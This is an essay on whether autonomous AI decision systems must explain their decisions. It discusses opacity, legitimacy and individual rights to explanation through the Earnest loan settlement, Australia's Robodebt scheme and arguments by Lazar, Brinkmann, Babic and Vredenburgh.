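# Must autonomous AI systems give reasons for their decisions? Legitimacy, safety and the presumption in favour of explainability

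## Decisions made by AI and the reasons behind them

Artificial intelligence systems now make decisions about people that clerks, officials and bank staff used to make. They refuse loans, stop welfare payments, take down social media posts and steer cars. Often nobody, not even the people who built the system, can say why it decided a particular case as it did. Such systems lack what is usually called explainability, which is roughly the possibility of telling the people concerned how and why a decision came about. Since the mid-2010s philosophers, lawyers, engineers and regulators have argued over whether AI systems that act on their own must have it. Some base the demand on legitimacy, meaning the rightfulness of the way someone exercises power, as distinct from whether the results are good. Others base it on safety. Critics reply that nobody asks for a scan of a judge's brain before accepting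 a verdict, and that machines should not have to meet a higher standard.

### Deciding and advising

An autonomous decision is one that an AI system makes and puts into effect without a person deciding the individual case. The person it concerns is the decision subject, and the organisation that uses the system is the deployer. Lending has clear examples. Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers for lenders, told investors in 2026 that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its side. (The figure counts loans, so it describes people who got the money. How many refusals the software handled alone is a separate number.)

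An advising system produces a recommendation, and a person then decides. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people, started a pilot of this kind, called WISeR, in six states in January 2026. Doctors can ask for approval before they carry out certain procedures, and private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS wants approvals to be automatic wherever possible, so the same software may decide approvals itself but only advise on refusals.

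Whether the software only advises depends on what the clinician does with its recommendation. If the clinician approves every recommendation, the software is in effect deciding autonomously. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' worry about automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output, which heavy workloads make worse. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors within the pilot's first three months, partly over patterns of denials that the agency questioned. These patterns do not show whether clinicians are deferring to the software, since they could come from clinicians who approve its refusals unread or from clinicians who make poor decisions of their own. To tell which, one would need to know how often reviewers depart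 from the recommendation and what information they have when they do.

### Where opacity comes from

An AI system is opaque when the people who need to know the grounds for its decisions cannot learn them. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) traces opacity to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle to learning why an AI system made a decision. Northpointe owns COMPAS, a program whose scores inform US courts' decisions about whom to detain before trial, and keeps its workings secret. OpenAI would not say what data it used to train GPT-4 or how large the model was.

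A deployed AI product remains complex even when the company publishes a great deal about it. The training data, several rounds of training, filters, interface or human moderators might account for a given result, and no single person understands them all. OpenAI released about 160 pages of documentation with GPT-4, which Lazar considers both useful disclosure and a sign of how much there was to understand.

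Inscrutability is a property of the model itself. Machine learning systems find their own patterns in data, and the largest encode billions or even trillions of relations between variables. These patterns need not be smooth or run in one direction. In a credit model, a slightly higher income could lower an applicant's score, or a small change in one field could reverse the result. An engineer with full access to the model's numbers might still be unable to explain why.

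An earlier list, in Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), has technical illiteracy where Lazar has complexity. Illiteracy is a fact about the audience, whereas complexity is a fact about the system. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) defines opacity in a way that allows for both. On its definition, a system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Opacity therefore comes in degrees and is always relative to a person, so a scoring formula can be opaque to a borrower but plain to the analyst who wrote it.

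The reason a system is opaque matters in practice because the remedies differ. Publishing the details of a model removes secrecy, but it does not help when even the model's makers cannot interpret it. A deployer who says that its system "cannot be explained" may mean that it will not explain the system, that nobody has done the work of tracing its decisions, or that no one currently knows how to.

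### Four words that people confuse

Writers in this field use its terms loosely. For example, what Vaassen calls transparency is close to what most others call explainability. The following usage is fairly common and keeps the ideas distinct.

*Transparency* means being open about a system, including that it is in use, what data went into it, how it performs, and perhaps its code. It can exist without much understanding. A lender that published every number inside a large neural network would be very transparent, but its customers would not understand its decisions any better.

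*Explainability* means that a particular audience can be given information that lets it understand how and why a decision was made. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, distinguish explaining a system in general, as one explains gravity or how to bake a cake, from explaining a single decision. They hold that an explanation of a single decision should answer at least one of these questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases had different results or two different cases had the same one. For example, a bank may be able to explain to customers how its scoring works in general but not be able to tell one of them why her neighbour got the loan and she didn't.

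*Interpretability* is narrower and is a property of the model itself. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, such as a scorecard that gives points for a dozen facts about an applicant and adds them up. A large neural network is not interpretable in this sense, though its deployer may still try to explain its decisions with a separate method that approximates, after the event, what the model did. The result, called a post-hoc explanation, may be wrong.

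*Justification* concerns whether the decision was a good one, and even a terrible decision can be explained completely. The difference between explanation and justification matters particularly to lawyers, who expect reason-giving to do more than show how a result arose. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) lists some of these further functions, including respecting the decision subject as an autonomous person and supporting the decision-maker's authority, and examines whether technical explanations can perform them. An applicant may learn which inputs affected her score without being given any reason to accept it.

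### One refused loan, three accounts of it

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the student loan lender Earnest Operations (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The case shows how these ideas differ. Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission.

The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes how Earnest used a scorecard model in refinancing student loans. Until September 2017, one of the inputs was the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a given college fail to repay. When staff recorded a refusal by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out some of the educational variables in the model. The office alleges that employees picked another reason if the real one was missing.

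Suppose, then, that a graduate applies in early 2017. Her own finances are middling, and her college's default rate drags her score below the line for approval. The menu has no entry for the college, so the employee selects "insufficient income", and that is what she reads in the letter. (The applicant and the wording are invented. The mechanism is the alleged one.)

Someone could truthfully tell a refused loan applicant that the software converted each input into a subscore, added the subscores, compared the total with a threshold and returned a refusal. This causal account gives no reason for or against lending to her. Vaassen gives an even less informative example, in which submitting an application caused the applicant to get a rejection letter. Too much detail is just as unhelpful. Someone turned down for a job wants to hear that their references were weak, not get a description of the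 hiring committee's neurons.

The operative reason is the consideration that actually produced the decision, here the college's default rate. Vaassen takes a test for it from the philosophy of causation. The test is whether the refusal would become an approval if the default rate changed and everything else in the application stayed the same. This is useful because it does not require the model to have beliefs or intentions, and many philosophers doubt that current systems have any.

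A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it led to that decision. If the graduate's income is too low for the repayments, "insufficient income" justifies the refusal even though it was not the deciding factor. It is open to dispute whether the default rate also justifies the refusal. A link between college and repayment would count in its favour, but the Attorney General alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

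Philosophers make much the same distinctions about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a sugar tax. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister may know this but introduce the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The article also uses Othello, who kills Desdemona because of an infidelity that never took place, to show that a person can act on a false consideration. Similarly, a mistaken entry in a credit file can lead to a refusal that no true fact supports.

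If the lender gives the graduate a justifying reason, her low income, instead of the operative one, her college, she may find a better-paid job, apply again and be rejected again. US credit rules require the operative reason. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the US consumer finance regulator, says that the stated reasons must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders must therefore explain their decisions, but they do not have to justify them. If a lender's scoring system rejects an applicant because of the age of her car, the lender must tell her so, even if she cannot see what the car has to do with creditworthiness, but it need not say how or why the car's age counted against her.

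Earnest also allegedly used a second model to generate reasons for refusals automatically and, when that model failed to produce one, left an employee to work out why the first model had declined the application. Working "without insight" into the first model's grounds, the employee could have done little better than guess.

### How a presumption works

Most people who want AI decisions to be explainable accept that there could be exceptions. Their view is naturally expressed as a defeasible presumption, a default that holds unless whoever wants an exception shows sufficient grounds for one.

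Courts often use presumptions. Suppose a government agency refuses someone a permit and he challenges the refusal. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe US practice, the court will usually assume that the agency decided correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If he brings none, he loses, and the agency does not have to prove that it was right. Unlike an ordinary reason, which is only weighed against opposing reasons, a presumption also determines who has to produce the opposing evidence or reasons, and who loses if nobody does.

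In that example the benefit of the doubt goes to the decision-maker. A presumption in favour of explainability would remove it, so a deployer could use an opaque system only if it made a good enough case for doing so. This would also reverse the usual order of a lawsuit. In most US civil cases, the person who complains must produce some evidence of a mistake or wrong before the other side owes any explanation. There are exceptions. In employment and housing, for example, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to shift the burden. What it takes to displace a presumption also varies, from slight evidence to a very strong showing on narrow grounds.

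### The argument in premises

An early and widely signed statement of the demand for explanation came from a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), researchers and others discussed in breakout sessions which basic principles they could all accept. Two of the 23 principles concern explanation. Principle 7 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Failure Transparency", reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Under Principle 8, "Judicial Transparency", any autonomous system involved in judicial decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit.

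These are modest demands. One applies only after harm and the other only in the courts, and it is not obvious that either covers a refused loan. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, called them "much too narrow" almost at once. Two days later, in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield proposed that it should *always* be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, an idea he called radical. He added that users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public would each need a different kind of account. An investigator needs data logs from something like an aircraft's flight recorder, while the owner of a care robot needs to be able to ask it why it just did something.

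The argument for a presumption falls between Asilomar and Winfield. It covers far more than accidents and courtrooms, and it allows exceptions. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A deployer whose AI system makes autonomous decisions about people exercises power over them.
2. Power over people is legitimate only if people can check the reasons behind its use.
3. Where the operative reasons for a system's decisions are hidden, hazards in the system are hidden too.
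4. Nobody should exercise power that others cannot check, or expose them to hidden hazards, without first showing sufficient grounds.
5. Therefore autonomous decisions should be explainable, unless the deployer shows that there are sufficient grounds for an exception.

The first premise uses "power" in Lazar's sense, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Lazar also defends a version of the second premise, on which those who govern must be able to show the governed that they do so legitimately. The third premise concerns safety, not politics. If a driverless car swerves off an empty road and its engineers cannot find out why, they do not know whether it will do so again or whether other cars running the same software will too.

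The fourth premise deserves more attention than it gets because it places the initial burden of justification on the deployer of an opaque system. Without it, the argument yields only two complaints about such systems, and a deployer could answer each by pointing to some benefit.

The arguments from legitimacy and safety are independent and can apply to different decisions. A benefits system that never made an error would still exercise power over claimants, so the legitimacy argument would still require checkable reasons. A robot that moves crates in an empty warehouse has no power over anyone, so only the safety argument, which concerns hidden hazards, could apply to it. If one argument fails, the conclusion may therefore still hold for some decisions but not others. "Explainable" in the conclusion means that an explanation is available when someone entitled to it asks, so a deployer could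 meet the standard without attaching reasons to every decision.

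## Why legitimate power needs reasons the public can check

Lazar argues that even when a benefits office pays everyone the right amount, claimants and even their neighbours should be able to find out how it arrived at its figures. The reason is not obvious, because such an office seems to have done its job. His argument supports the premise about legitimacy in the case for explainability.

### From power to publicity

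Lazar starts from the claim that power over others is presumptively objectionable, even when those who hold it mean well. Suppose an official can stop a claimant's benefits and the claimant can do nothing comparable in return. The claimant is then at risk of wrongful interference and stands below the official in a hierarchy. If the official has the same power over everyone in town, the town does not govern itself either. The values at stake are individual liberty, relational equality (living among people who recognise one another as moral equals) and collective self-determination.

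A good enough result can outweigh these objections, but it does not remove them. The fact that a ruler is a dictator gives his subjects a reason to overthrow him, even if he is wise and kind. A good result excuses objectionable means only if nobody could have achieved a comparable result by less objectionable ones.

Lazar therefore looks for conditions that would answer the objections and not merely outweigh them, and he finds two. The first, procedural legitimacy, requires the powerful to use their power in the right way. They must keep within limits set beforehand, apply clear public rules consistently, let a person who faces an adverse decision see the evidence and reply, and answer afterwards for what they did. The second, proper authority, requires that the right people hold the power. For those who govern, this means that the governed have authorised them democratically.

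These conditions are more demanding when the stakes are higher. In one of Lazar's examples, someone who is loved and does not love back has power over the lover, but must meet almost no procedural standards. The conditions are strictest where the stakes are high and the power is used to govern, meaning to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works.

Both conditions, Lazar argues, depend on publicity: the people who authorise power must be able to find out whether its holders use it legitimately and have the authority to do so. For procedural legitimacy this is partly a practical matter, since nobody can hold officials to rules without knowing whether they kept them. But Lazar also thinks that equality consists partly in how people understand their relations with each other. Citizens who cannot tell whether officials are treating them as equals do not yet enjoy equal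 standing. (The facts matter too. Someone who wrongly believes that an official is slighting him has not lost his equal standing.)

To explain what proper authority requires, Lazar compares authorising someone with consenting to something. Uninformed consent is of doubtful validity, and so is authorising people to act in ways one cannot discover. Part of the purpose of consent is to show others that they need not intervene, and consent they cannot detect fails to do this. If a man secretly lends his car to a friend while abroad, a neighbour who sees the friend driving off still has reason, as far as the neighbour can tell, to intervene. People also need to know that their consent or authorisation is in force before they can withdraw it.

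To check how someone is using power, and by what right, people need to know who made each decision and how. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions.

### The litter constables

Lazar tests the link between authority and publicity with an invented case. The residents of a town decide to appoint 100 special constables with the power to penalise littering. A computer picks the constables at random and notifies each one directly, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter that he did not drop. If she had real authority, her order alone would give him some reason to obey and would give bystanders a reason not to interfere. But neither she nor anyone else can show that she is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give her authority.

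The missing record makes it hard to believe that the litter constable has authority she merely cannot prove. A plain-clothes police officer who has lost her badge is still a police officer, and a passer-by who ignores her has an excuse but has arguably still failed in a duty. Her station can vouch for her tomorrow, though, whereas nobody will ever be able to tell the constable from an impostor. Any authority the constable has therefore gives people no more reason to obey her than to obey an impostor.

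But the case supports only part of the publicity requirement. If the town issued numbered badges and kept a list in the town hall, the problem would disappear, even if nobody knew why the computer had picked these 100 people or why this constable had singled out this passer-by. Authority here requires a way to trace the decision back to whoever authorised it.

The demand for the reasons behind decisions needs further support, which comes partly from procedural legitimacy and partly from another of Lazar's comparisons. He imagines a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good. A community whose officials rely on a model that nobody understands is to some degree in the horoscope reader's position. This applies particularly to officials who act in the community's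 name, since they commit it to their values as well as their actions.

### What deployers must explain, and to whom

Lazar argues that deployers owe explanations first to the political community and only then to the decision subject. Someone who receives the right decision from the wrong authority may have no complaint, he reasons, but everyone else still does, because they share the right to determine who exercises power and how. Decision subjects may also have claims on other grounds. A deployer can therefore often explain the decision system as a whole instead of each case, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow.

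The duty also does not extend to the technical workings of the model. To check a benefits system, a citizen would want to know which rules it applies and whether anyone changed them to make them easier to program. She would also want to know what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in a claim could reverse the result, and who made the choices that shaped it. An agency can answer most of this without tracing a calculation through the model. To look for racial discrimination, for example, investigators can compare cases that differ in race but match in every other relevant respect, although Lazar warns that models are good at finding proxies for race.

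Even with this limit, a deployer needs some knowledge of what a model responds to, though not an account of its inner workings. Lazar also wants to know whether a system decides for the right reasons, for instance whether it relies on a correlation when the decision calls for a causal relationship. He thinks developers should, where possible, use models that let people identify how much each feature contributed to a decision. Learning these things requires probing the model, and some models may be too inscrutable for probing to settle the matter.

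### Robodebt

An Australian scandal shows what an explanation at this level can expose. In 2015 the government began a scheme to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme became known as Robodebt because it issued automated debt notices. It relied heavily on "income averaging", according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in 2022.

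Averaging takes a person's income over a long period, typically a year, and spreads it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She has earned $26,000, so averaging credits her with $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She then appears to have undeclared earnings and a debt to repay. As the government used it, the method was inaccurate and unlawful.

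Australia's Robodebt scheme recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to the broadcaster SBS. The Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

Averaging is arithmetic that a schoolchild could do. A competent citizen needed to know which rule the government was applying and whether the law allowed it. Some officials had reason from the start to doubt that it did. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that in November 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". SBS reports that the department did not pass the advice on. In the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023),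 Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light".

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that an appeals tribunal struck down the use of averaging in many decisions, yet the scheme stayed in place until 2019. A claimant could win her own appeal while the same rule kept producing debts for other people. This is a good argument for Lazar's focus on the system, since the fault lay in a rule that applied to everyone.

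Lazar himself cites Robodebt as a system that applied a rule it should not have applied, as a class action revealed. (He writes that the rule had been deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s, but the official account, given above, is that it was found unlawful in 2019.) The case is imperfect evidence for the publicity requirement because averaging also produced wrong sums, so people who cared only about accuracy would have condemned it too. A clearer example would be an agency that paid everyone a fair amount under a rule that no legislature had approved.

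### Public authorities, public reasons and public belief

Robodebt also shows why the requirement is especially strict for public authorities. They act under laws made by a legislature, so citizens need to be able to connect a decision to those laws and to the facts of the case. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that a decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if the authority cannot make that connection in a way accessible to the people affected.

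Machine learning can break the connection even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a fraud model flags a claimant because she resembles people the agency once overpaid. The resemblance may be an excellent predictor, but it is largely a fact about other people, and a statute listing the grounds for stopping benefits is unlikely to include it.

A reason can also be publicly known and still be a bad basis for imposing a decision on people. In a tradition associated with the philosopher John Rawls, those who exercise political power must rely on "public reasons", which all reasonable citizens could accept despite their different religious and moral views. An agency that openly ranked claimants by star sign would be explaining its decisions but failing this standard. A lender faces the same difficulty when it defends its scores by citing a disputed personality test, or its own view of how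 many wrongful refusals are tolerable.

Lazar does not rule out requiring reasons that all citizens could accept, but thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on record, so that people can object to them. Putting reasons on record should at least come first, because nobody can judge whether all citizens could accept a reason without knowing what it is.

Abiri writes mainly about perceived legitimacy, the belief of those subject to power that it is exercised rightfully. Opacity damages this belief because people who cannot tell why a system acted tend to see even its accurate decisions as arbitrary, and may resist them. Where nobody can explain individual decisions, Abiri would accept substitutes. A deployer could publish stable principles about what the system is meant to do and not do, send short letters in plain language when the consequences are serious, and offer a predictable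 way to have a decision reviewed.

These substitutes resemble what Lazar asks for, but the two arguments can lead to different conclusions. Abiri cites survey research from China in which orderly legal form alone raised perceived legitimacy, even for online censorship. If people can accept censorship because it looks lawful, they can also accept an AI system because of a well-written letter that conceals the real rule. Perceived legitimacy gives a deployer a practical motive to explain itself, but it does not show that people should believe the explanation or accept the power.

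### Can power be legitimate if nobody can tell?

Not everyone agrees that legitimacy depends on publicity. Brinkmann (2023) argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that a government can be legitimate or illegitimate even if ordinary people have no feasible way of finding out which.

One of Brinkmann's two arguments begins with the widely accepted view that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate. People of average ability cannot always detect extreme injustice. Many members of slave-owning and colonial societies, for example, were in no position to see what was wrong with those societies. On a smaller scale, Brinkmann describes a talented working-class student of colour at a prejudiced elite college. His tutors judge him more harshly than they judge his peers, his classmates denigrate him, his work suffers and he drops out. The dean, who is not openly prejudiced, sees only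 demanding teachers and a student who could not keep up, and the student may come to agree. People who cannot see an injustice may also be unable to see that the power behind it is illegitimate.

The other argument is that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the existing order, but that order also shapes what its members can notice and imagine. If power could be illegitimate only when everyone was in a position to know it, the deepest criticisms of a society would be impossible.

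Brinkmann and Lazar disagree partly over the meaning of "legitimate". Brinkmann calls power legitimate if it is at least permissible, so any grave and avoidable injustice counts against it. Lazar asks separately whether power serves good ends, how its holders use it and what right they have to it, and he applies the publicity requirement to the last two questions. Citizens may be able to find out which rules an agency follows and who approved them without being able to see that the rules are unjust. This distinction does not resolve the student's case, however, because treating like cases alike is one of Lazar's own procedural standards, and the dean cannot see that his college violates it.

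A better reply is that the obstacle in Brinkmann's examples lies in the observers, whereas a deployer that uses an opaque system adds another. A dean's blindness doesn't justify destroying the marks. Brinkmann also notes that it can take statistical work to see an injustice that accumulates across a group, and that work requires records. He opens with a conscript whose government forces him to fight in a just war but keeps the justification secret, which he finds "morally troubling, to say the least". So something is wrong even when the hidden reasons are good.

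Brinkmann considers a weaker view, that legitimacy should be as knowable as possible. He objects that this turns a strict condition into one aim among others, and that it would be implausible to choose a theory of legitimacy mainly by how well it served that aim. He does allow that transparency might count in a theory's favour when balanced against other concerns. His argument is about theories, not institutions, and it gives no reason to reject a default in favour of explainability that a deployer can override with sufficient grounds. It does weaken the stronger claim that power which citizens cannot check is never legitimate, which is hard to defend if legitimacy is all or nothing. Lazar thinks that legitimacy comes in degrees, in which case hidden power could be less legitimate than it should be without being wholly illegitimate.

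### Reasons for permitting the system

Critics can also accept that power needs public reasons but object that, once citizens have good public reasons for permitting an AI system, they do not also need the system to give reasons for its decisions.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) points out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. The paper attributes trust in medicines mostly to institutions, such as clinical trials and regulators that care about patient safety. An AI tool that detects cancers could go through a similar process, with trials before approval, a decision about public funding, professional guidelines for its use and audits afterwards. At each stage someone would have to give reasons that others can inspect and challenge. If that is enough for a drug whose mechanism is not fully understood,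 it is not clear why software should have to meet a further test, especially if the test would keep a useful tool from patients.

Lazar could accept much of this, since he too favours explanations of whole systems and does not require technical ones. The remaining dispute is over how much the people who approve a system must know about it. People who approve a drug mainly need to know what it does to patients, which trials can measure. A benefits system applies legal rules to people who cannot opt out, so whoever approves it must also know which rules it applies.

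Robodebt had a public rationale that people could understand, but that rationale did not reveal that the method of calculating the debts was unlawful. The minister presented the scheme as a budget measure to recover money that people supposedly owed, and many voters may have thought that an excellent reason to permit it.

Approval also cannot show what went wrong in a particular case. A tribunal hearing an appeal must either know what the system relied on or decide the case afresh on grounds it can state. The objection is therefore most convincing for low-risk tools that advise a doctor, where researchers can measure the results and the patient can refuse. Legitimacy may require only public reasons for approving such tools. The objection is much less convincing for systems that enforce rules on people.

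### Justifying the decision instead of explaining it

Babic and colleagues go further and propose that justification should take the place of explanation. The usual methods of explaining complex models, they argue, promise the operative reasons for a decision and cannot deliver them. What people affected by a decision really have a right to is justifying reasons. (Their own terms are "motivating" and "normative" reasons.)

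Their legal analogy is an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to uncover what really moved her. They also give the example of Tom, who is 57th in a queue for a kidney. The first 50 places have gone to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the next 50, including Tom's, to Black patients in their twenties in good health. People could not judge whether this is acceptable from a list of the inputs that lowered Tom's score. They would have to argue about need, likely benefit and equal treatment.

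They are right that an explanation is not enough. But their own examples suggest that a justification is not enough either. They consider whether even Tom's queue might be defensible if the hospital had drawn lots for the places. Whether it did draw lots is a fact about how the queue came about, and only an explanation can supply it. (A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10^29 draws, so it would be reasonable to ask for the records.)

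They also imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. They argue that people could understand this algorithm completely and be right not to trust it. But if the same algorithm were opaque, the hospital could justify a driver's low ranking with true and relevant facts about his age and chances of survival, and never discover the penalty for the car.

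The appeal court analogy is less helpful than it seems. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to the court, so a judge's real motive can matter. Courts can usually ignore motives because so much else is already public, including who the judge is, what evidence she heard and what law she applied. Lazar wants roughly this kind of explanation from deployers. He had already considered whether justifications might be enough, and replied that they show only that a decision was good, not that the right people reached it in the right way. People may also need an explanation most when a decision is unjustified.

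### Companies that govern

Lazar applies the argument to companies as well as states, because some companies govern too. Copyright is his clearest example. Governments generally exempt online platforms from liability for pirated material if they promptly block it. Platforms want to minimise costs and legal risk, so their algorithms predictably remove more than the law requires. In effect, they are rewriting copyright law without authorisation. Since they are enforcing public law on the state's behalf, the public has much the same claim to an explanation from them as it would have from the state.

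Where legislators have not set rules, platforms make their own about which posts stay up and who sees them. Demoting a single post may matter little, but together such decisions shape public debate. Lazar therefore considers it more urgent to explain the ranking system than to explain what happened to each post.

Lazar doubts that users' agreement to a platform's terms does much to make its power legitimate. The data one person shares can reveal things about others who agreed to nothing, and consent carries weight only if people have a reasonable alternative. Leaving the digital world altogether is not a reasonable alternative. This objection works well against a dominant search engine but badly against one shoe shop among hundreds.

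A company does not gain authority by explaining its decisions, though an explanation can show that it lacks authority. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about content and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court would. Abiri grants that such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary, but they do not show why Meta should have so much power over public speech. Abiri proposes that public institutions take over part of the rule-making, for example through industry codes supervised by a regulator. This fits Lazar's account, in which power must ultimately be authorised by the public, not just by a chief executive.

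For companies that affect what people can buy or borrow, the force of the argument depends on their reach. A small lender has power over a borrower it refuses but hardly governs anyone. It also pursues its own business and does not claim to act in the public's name, so the comparison with the horoscope reader does not apply. The argument is stronger if most lenders buy their scores from the same firm, because that firm's design choices then determine who can borrow across a whole market, much as Northpointe's choices about COMPAS can affect detention decisions in dozens of US jurisdictions. The public would have a strong claim to know the firm's rules, its data and who is responsible for them, even if a regulator received the details on the public's behalf, but not to a justification of every score. If the borrower refused by the small lender is entitled to its reasons, that is because the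 decision was about her, and the publicity argument adds little to her claim.

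## What is owed to the person a decision is about

A borrower whom a small lender turns down wants to know why and whether she can do anything about it, even if she doesn't care who governs the credit market. *The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021), gives the fullest argument that the borrower has a right to know, based on her own interests rather than the public's.

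### How an interest becomes a right

People have an interest in many things they have no right to, such as a generous boss. Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on decision-makers' discretion. These limits burden decision-makers and sometimes other people, so they need a strong defence. A limit amounts to a right only if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and does so better than the alternatives would. The burden it imposes must also be one that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

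Vredenburgh focuses on our interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to satisfy them, and getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Planning depends on correction, because it makes little sense to spend two years on a qualification if you could lose the job to a clerical error and do nothing about it.

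Vredenburgh argues that hierarchical institutions must support self-advocacy if people cannot reasonably avoid them. Her argument also covers such institutions when they are private if they distribute goods that matter for justice, such as credit, but it does not cover every club or employer. Those at the top of a hierarchy can impose duties and hand out benefits, but often know little about the lives of those below, who may not know the rules. People who cannot leave need some protection against arbitrary treatment. Most people accept, for example, that a state may punish someone only if they had the opportunity to obey the law. Competition for scarce jobs is likewise unfair if only some candidates can find out what it takes to get one.

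Opacity threatens all of this. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. never learns what crime he is accused of or what the court's rules are, so he can neither obey the law nor defend himself. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh applies her argument to any opaque institution, automated or not.

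### Adapting beforehand and contesting afterwards

Someone who hopes to get a loan next year needs different information from someone who thinks last week's refusal was a mistake. To help people plan ahead, Vredenburgh proposes causal explanations, which give the relevant rule along with what generally causes the outcome the rule is meant to reward. A lender might say that it looks for a low debt-to-income ratio, and that people who clear their card debts first usually manage a new loan better. This information is about borrowers in general, not the inner workings of the model. Vredenburgh prefers causal explanations partly because they discourage gaming. If a university ranking counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university that knows only what the ranking counts has a reason to build a gym, whether or not its students benefit.

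For contesting a decision, Vredenburgh proposes normative explanations, which give the rule and the main reasons for thinking that it is a good rule and that it applies to the case. A critic could reply that people only need evidence that something has gone wrong, which is easier to provide. Vredenburgh discusses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained of discrimination to the federal agency that enforces employment law, though no employer had explained anything.

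She answers by imagining other Kyles, whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would not have complained, because non-experts seldom see what is objectionable about a given test or variable. Someone who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that credit scores are doubtful evidence of it. Knowing the employer's reason would give her something to dispute. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) go further in *All you need is…. justification*, arguing that understanding why a decision is correct is more useful than transparency to people who want to contest it.

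Vredenburgh thinks people can usually contest a decision without knowing what moved the decision-maker in their case. After campaigners publicised the averaging method behind Robodebt, claimants could show that their own debts were wrong. Similarly, the statistics that can shift the burden in US discrimination cases reveal a troubling pattern without revealing anyone's motives.

But claimants could use the averaging rule because the government actually applied it. The graduate in the Earnest example, whose letter gave her income and not her college as the reason, would contest the wrong factor. Normative explanations therefore help only if the stated rule is the one applied.

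Even a true explanation may not be enough. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her because her credit history was too short and her debts too high for her income. If she thinks the figures are wrong, she also needs to see the evidence and to have somewhere to take her challenge. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process, but adds that an appeals process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

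### Whether the cost is tolerable

An explanation that anyone can follow may leave out factors that mattered, while a complete one may be useless to people who cannot afford an expert. Decision-makers could avoid this problem by tailoring each explanation to its reader, but that would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that they instead provide a high-level description of their rules and free experts to help people use it.

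Welfare caseworkers already do this job in many places. When Indiana piloted automated decisions about benefit eligibility, claimants received refusal notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Previously they could have called a caseworker and learned that a signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, such as employers repeatedly rejecting people with the same diagnosis as Behm.

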